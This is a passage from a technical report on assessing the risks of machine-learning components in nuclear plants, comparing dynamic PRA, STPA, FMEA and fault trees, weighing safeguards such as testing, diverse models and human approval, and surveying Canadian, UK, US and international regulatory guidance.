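Dynamic PRA simulates how an accident develops instead of using the fixed trees of conventional PRA. For the cooling case, a plant simulator would calculate the water level at each time step, the AI model would receive that level with realistic sensor errors, and a simulated crew would respond to its advice after a random delay. The simulation includes the feedback loop because the crew's actions change the next water level. Analysts would run the simulation many times and count how often the core overheats.

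Even a very simple version shows what the tree missed. Let the forecast error be anywhere from 5 minutes too short to 5 minutes too long, the display delay from 0 to 5 minutes, and the crew's response time from 5 to 10 minutes. If all values in these ranges are equally likely and independent, then

$$P(\text{error} + \text{display delay} + \text{response time} > 15) = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

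A crew that always waits for the AI's advice starts cooling too late in about one accident in 12, even though every part meets its specification.

A realistic simulation takes far more work. To observe about 100 cases of an event with a probability of one in 10,000, analysts need a million runs, unless they use methods that concentrate on rare events. They must also make assumptions about how the simulated crew responds to advice. As with NAMAC, the results are close to a best case if the same simulator produced the training data. Bui and colleagues' simulation of AI-driven maintenance, described earlier, takes a similar approach to cracks that grow over years.

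### Which method finds more?

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared three of these methods on the same three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, and listed safety requirements for the software.

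| Method | Share of all listed requirements | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements even per minute, about 45% more than fault trees. It might have done better still without the two-hour limit on each session. But the shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they seem to show how much each method contributed to the combined lists, not what share of the real hazards it found. A longer list may also contain more trivial entries. Each combination of method and system had only one group, so a single strong group could have noticeably affected the result. The students had little experience of safety analysis, so the experiment is weak evidence about nuclear analysts who have built fault trees for years.

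The paper also mentions a comparison on an aircraft braking system, in which STPA found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted. Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat it.

A 2013 EPRI report also compares methods for the nuclear industry, discussing the strengths and weaknesses of common methods for digital systems. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory list FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA among the methods it covers. VTT reasons from how the methods work that STPA should in theory find everything that HAZOP and FMEA find, and more, but its comparison did not test this. There seems to be no published comparison on a nuclear system with a learned component, so nobody can say which method would find the most problems with the model in the cooling case.

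### Why plants keep fault trees

Fault trees have practical advantages over the other methods. Plants already have them, along with years of failure data for many of the basic events. They show which events contribute most to the risk, so a plant can decide what to fix first. A reviewer can also check each gate separately, which is much harder with a large simulation's code. This advantage shrinks as trees grow, though. The tree for the shutdown system in the first RESHA study had more than a million cut sets of up to six events.

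STPA yields no probabilities, so by itself it cannot show whether late advice matters more than a stuck valve. In a 2021 Nuclear Energy Institute proposal described by Bao and colleagues, analysts work around this by using STPA to find unsafe actions, then setting the failure probability of the whole digital system to 1 in the plant's existing PRA. The rise in core damage frequency determines how much protection the system needs. For the feedwater aid, this would mean assuming that its advice is always wrong, which gives 30 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, compared with 1.0 without the aid. Bao and colleagues object that such a cautious assumption can hide the safety benefits of digital equipment.

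The methods work better together. VTT describes the analysis of software for a reactor protection system in which engineers first looked for hazards with FMEA and HAZOP, then built fault trees only for the most significant ones, because trees for everything would have taken too long. In the cooling case, STPA could identify late advice as a hazard and the simulation could estimate its probability at one in 12. In the feedwater tree, where the main feedwater and its backup both fail once in 10,000 years, this event would contribute

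$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

That is more than four times the 1.8 per million from all the other causes in the tree, so late advice would be the first thing to fix. Advising the crew to start 20 minutes before the predicted limit would remove the problem as long as every part stays within its specification, but the crew would have five minutes less to restart a pump and avoid contaminating the containment building.

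## Which safeguards stop the error, and what do regulators ask for?

A plant has several chances to stop a model's error before it contributes to an accident. Three faults from earlier sections show what each safeguard can and cannot do:

- A monitor for standby pumps learned from repair records that count early bearing wear as healthy (a data fault).
- A diagnosis model trained on absolute containment pressure receives gauge pressure, so a leak that doubles the pressure looks normal (an integration fault).
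- A classifier rates an oil leak as minor, so a standby pump that would stop after a few hours goes unrepaired (a latent maintenance fault).

These cases, and the figures in this section's examples, are illustrative.

### Checking the data and testing the model

Software that checks for missing or impossible values would not find the bearing fault, because the records are complete and plausible. An engineer has to compare the labels with other evidence, such as an inspection that shows how long a bearing had been wearing. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label, so the check can be small, though it still takes an expert's time. The check would miss events that nobody recorded and faults that arise later when engineers connect the model to the plant.

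Independent testing can find the bearing fault too, but only if the testers get their labels from another source. To find the pressure mix-up, they have to test the installed system with the plant's own signals. To find the oil leak fault, they need enough serious reports about safety equipment.

A test result also applies only to the conditions of the test. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US NRC make this point in their joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Their example is a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building, which could perform differently if a plant used it in a room with safety equipment. Retraining can also introduce new biases, so a plant has to repeat its tests after each update, which is probably the largest burden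 of this safeguard.

The three regulators go further and write that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe, because they are too complex. That seems right for a system that must almost never fail, but it is less convincing for the feedwater aid, for which about 125 representative tests without a failure could be enough.

### Filters and limits

A novelty filter such as DARE, which rejects predictions far from the training data, helps when the plant changes, for instance after a switch to new fuel. It would probably miss all three faults. The worn bearing's vibration resembles readings labelled healthy in the training data, the gauge reading looks like normal pressure, and the oil leak report may resemble old reports that staff also underrated. The filter's drawback is lost output, since it rejected about a quarter of the network's predictions in DARE's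 main test.

Conventional software can instead limit what the model can do. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest limiting its inputs and outputs this way, because a plant that can rely on the limits doesn't need to trust the model as much. For the report classifier, a rule could let the model raise the priority of a report about a safety pump but require a person to approve a low rating. If 5% of a plant's 15,000 yearly reports concern such equipment, staff would have to read 750 a year, or about three per working day. The rule would work whatever caused the low rating, as long as the software recognised that the report was about a safety pump.

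Such limits are harder to set for the bearing monitor, because "healthy" has to be an allowed output and a limit that allows it would not block a false one.

### Does a second model help?

Plants often protect a function with two different technologies so that one defect does not disable both. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect this principle, called diversity, to remain useful for AI. But two models can have different architectures and still share the cause of their errors:

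- If they learn from the same repair records, both learn that early wear is healthy.
- If they train on the same simulator, both inherit its simplifications, such as point kinetics.
- If they read the same gauge sensor, both receive a 1 when they should receive a 2.

The feedwater example shows how much this matters. Suppose a second model joins the first, and each gives wrong advice in 5% of accidents. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

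$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

with *p* = 0.05. Assume that the choice is between starting the cooling and waiting, so two wrong models agree. When the models disagree, the operators ignore both and fail 1% of the time, as they would without an aid.

| Correlation of errors | Both models wrong | Models disagree | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
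| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1.8 |

Without any aid, the figure is 1.0. Two models with independent errors would more than halve the risk, but if the correlation between their errors is above about 0.42, using the pair is worse than using no aid. The models also disagree less often as the correlation rises, so the crew gets fewer warnings.

Experiments have found that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 versions of the same program, which students at two universities had written independently. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if the versions failed independently. None of the programs used machine learning.

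Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to four-option questions would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and developers differed. If a plant uses one language model to check licensing documents written by another, the checker may therefore miss errors that both models make. The 60% figure is not the ρ in the formula, and it does not apply to networks that diagnose accidents.

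Developers could measure how much their own models' errors overlap by counting how many of one model's errors the other also makes. If both models trained on the same simulator, the test data should come from another source.

A check based on different evidence is likely to help more than another network. Staff could test the bearing's oil for metal particles, or use a separate pressure sensor with a fixed alarm for the containment. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend pairing AI with the simplest technology that can prevent harm, partly because engineers understand how simple equipment fails. The extra sensors cost money and need maintenance, and staff have to investigate each disagreement.

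### Human approval

A person can stop an error if they have time, other information and a reason to look. An operator whose own display shows containment pressure rising would have good reason to question a diagnosis of normal operation. A supervisor who sees only the label "minor" has nothing to compare it with, but one who reads the technician's description of the oil leak might ask how long the oil would last. The experiments described earlier suggest that people check less when automation is usually right.

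The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. Where a failure could significantly affect safety, they also consider whether people can verify the system's output before acting on it. If verification may take too long, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to make up for its failure.

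A diagnosis aid could need stricter treatment in a fast accident than in a slow one. It seems to belong in the less demanding group because it only advises, but the crew's approval adds little protection if they have five minutes to act and need ten to check the advice.

### When the AI hands over to a person

The problem is harder if AI also controls equipment. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that the essential test for higher automation is whether control can pass between the AI and the operator, in either direction, with acceptable risk. They distinguish five levels of automation, and today's decision support is level 2. Handover becomes an issue at level 3, where people and the machine share control, and at level 4, where the machine controls the process under human supervision.

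The paper uses STPA to find ways a handover from machine to operator can go wrong. The machine may not detect that it needs help, or may request it too late. The operator may take over without understanding the state of the plant, or start to take over and not finish. The paper cites an event at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, in which staff did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods. Power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, and coolant pressure also rose. The paper does not mention any learned component in that event.

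Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to notice a request to take over, 60 to understand the situation and 10 to act. The total of 90 seconds is more than twice the time available in the Arkansas event, so a person cannot be the fallback for such an event, however good the display is. Handing over to an operator early in an accident would also conflict with the aim of needing no human action for the first half hour.

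CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional systems and notice when one goes wrong, whereas many AI systems show little of how they reach an output. An operator who takes over from an AI would need to know at least its last action, the readings it used and why it is giving up control. The regulators also want designers to consider when and how control can return to the AI.

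One safeguard is to keep operators practised at taking over from the AI. If a handover happens once in ten years and the plant has six crews, each crew would face one every 60 years on average, so nearly all its practice has to come from a simulator. The three regulators say that training may need to cover recognising AI failures, taking control and restoring the AI afterwards, and they suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists. This would be harder to arrange if AI did most of the work. Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy thinks AI could reduce the human share in running a plant to 5%, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher.

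Mascherona and colleagues base acceptability on the UK's legal duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company has to show that every reasonable precaution is in place and that further ones would cost grossly more than they gain. For handovers, Mascherona and colleagues propose to:

1. Find and address the possible causes of a bad handover in the particular design.
2. Apply established good practice, including industry standards.
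3. Add safety margins and further layers of protection against causes that nobody has found.
4. If necessary, include the handover in a probabilistic risk assessment to show that the risk is tolerable.

The last step would need the probability that a crew takes over successfully, and the paper gives no figures for this. It presents a general analysis and suggests automated reactor startup as a first case study. It also assumes the AI is suitable for the task, so a good handover would not be enough to approve a system.

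A smooth handover also helps only if it is triggered. The diagnosis model with the wrong pressure signal classifies the plant as normal, so it won't trigger a handover, and something outside the model has to raise the alarm. Mascherona and colleagues list missed triggers, faulty feedback and gaps in training data among the hazards, but a smoother handover would not fix them.

### Protection that does not use the model

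The automatic protection system has its own sensors and fixed limits. If the diagnosis model misses the leak because of the pressure mix-up, the protection system can still shut down the reactor and start injecting water. It works regardless of why the model was wrong, which makes it the strongest safeguard against bad advice in a fast accident.

The protection system does much less against the bearing and oil leak faults. It sends a start signal to the standby pump, but the pump still stops after a few hours. A design error can also weaken the protection, because a limit from a faulty safety analysis may be too high.

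More frequent demands on the protection system also add risk. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often and forces the reactor to shut down. If less maintenance similarly doubled how often main feedwater is lost, from once in ten years to once in five, the core damage frequency in the feedwater example would double from 1.8 to 3.6 per million reactor-years, even with all the safety equipment as reliable as before.

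| Safeguard | Bearing wear labelled healthy | Wrong pressure signal | Oil leak rated minor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | Yes, with other evidence for the labels | No | Only if it re-examines old ratings | Expert time |
| Independent test | Yes, with labels from another source | Yes, on the installed system | Yes, with enough serious reports | Repeating it after updates |
| Novelty filter | Probably not | No | Probably not | Correct output withheld |
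| Second method | Yes, with different evidence | Yes, with a separate sensor | Yes, if someone inspects the pump | Equipment and disagreements |
| Human approval | Only if the person checks the pump | Often, with another display | Only if the person reads the report | Time and attention |
| Protection without the model | No | Limits the harm | No | Equipment and unneeded shutdowns |

### Rules and advice

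Most of what authorities have published about AI in nuclear plants is advice. The binding rules are older and apply whatever technology a plant uses. US plants must follow NRC regulations and the technical specifications in their licences, and correct problems that could affect safety. UK plants must meet their licence conditions and keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are voluntary unless a regulator, licence or contract requires them. IEC 61226 sorts a plant's functions into categories by their importance to safety, and IEC 61513 sets general requirements for the systems that perform them. IEC 60880 covers software for the most important functions, category A, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C.

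These standards were written for conventional systems. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend starting with them and then looking for gaps that the AI creates. They think AI-specific nuclear standards are unlikely to be ready soon. The IEC has published a technical report on AI in nuclear facilities, IEC TR 63468 (2023), but Håkansson and Blackett explain that it sets no requirements and concentrates on uses outside safety systems.

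The three regulators state at the start that their joint principles are neither requirements nor guidance. They also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so they rely on other equipment in the surrounding system to make a failure tolerable.

On a web page updated on 5 November 2026, the US NRC still described its existing framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. This view rests on an October 2024 assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 of the guides. Some assume that a person performs a task, and others describe testing programmes that may leave out AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the assessment found the guides adequate for safety-related software but possibly in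 need of additions.

The contractor that did the assessment recommended new guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. In September 2025 the NRC's working group favoured various kinds of guidance documents. Its least preferred options included new regulations and making no changes. Dennis also notes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

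The NRC could be right that its existing rules are enough, even though none are specifically for AI. A rule that a safety pump must work, for example, applies whether a person or a classifier sorts the repair reports. *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece in Fierce Network, calls the NRC's position contradictory. Critics have a stronger point about evidence, because the pump rule does not tell a plant how to show that the classifier is good enough.

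The most visible change in late 2026 is in terminology. After an executive order of 29 September, the NRC began using "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies on its *Super Intelligence* page. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI and sets no rules for plants.

Regulators are also practising on invented cases. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a project in which one national laboratory prepares a mock application for an AI safety system and another evaluates it. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists the report as still a draft in March 2026. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise with a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in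 real time. Such exercises should help, since Verma and Williams (2025) found that few published safety-case studies dealt with AI. They also found that the level of certainty nuclear plants need would be hard to reach with a safety case.

In December 2025, Håkansson and Blackett reported that the UK regulator planned to give its inspectors new guidance on AI within twelve months. The Swedish regulator commissioned their research, but the report does not set Swedish policy. Håkansson and Blackett call for more validation on real plant data and for standards on how accurate and transparent an AI system has to be. The Swedish regulator saw no need for specific further action in the short term but intends to follow developments.

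In 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its considerations for deploying AI. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that the document treats AI strictly as an aid, subject to validation, human control and risk management, and never as a substitute for human expertise.

### Would the requirements have caught the three faults?

The table assumes that a plant follows each text conscientiously.

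| Source | Status | Bearing wear labelled healthy | Wrong pressure signal | Oil leak rated minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK law and licences | Binding | Not directly | Not directly | Requires a repair once staff recognise the problem |
| IEC standards for conventional systems | Binding where adopted | Probably not | Probably, through integration tests | Mostly outside their scope |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Principles | Probably, through data checks | Probably, through checks of data exchange | Possibly, through verification of outputs |
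| Proposals in Dennis | Under consideration in 2025 | Probably, if data quality includes labels | Possibly | Possibly, through tests on rare events |
| IAEA considerations | Advice | Only if validation uses other labels | If validation covers the installed system | Only if the person in control reads the report |
| Håkansson and Blackett | Research | Only if the plant data have correct labels | Possibly, through tests on plant data | Not directly |
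| Mascherona and colleagues | Research proposal | No | Possibly, through the hazard analysis | No |

The texts most likely to help find the bearing fault are not binding. The pressure mix-up is better covered, because engineers have long tested connections between conventional systems.

The oil leak is the hardest case because the classifier runs on an office server, so the standards for safety software probably do not apply to it, although its mistake can disable a safety pump. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC offer three useful questions for such tools: whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. A plant that asked them would see that this classifier can hide a fault, even though it does not act on the pump directly.

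Requiring tests of the pump could work better than setting requirements for the classifier. If technicians ran the pump for as long as an accident might require, they would find the fault whatever the classifier's output. Long runs wear the pump and take staff time, so plants cannot do them often. If the advanced monitoring described in the 2025 report for the NRC replaced these runs, the plant would lose a check that does not depend on a model.
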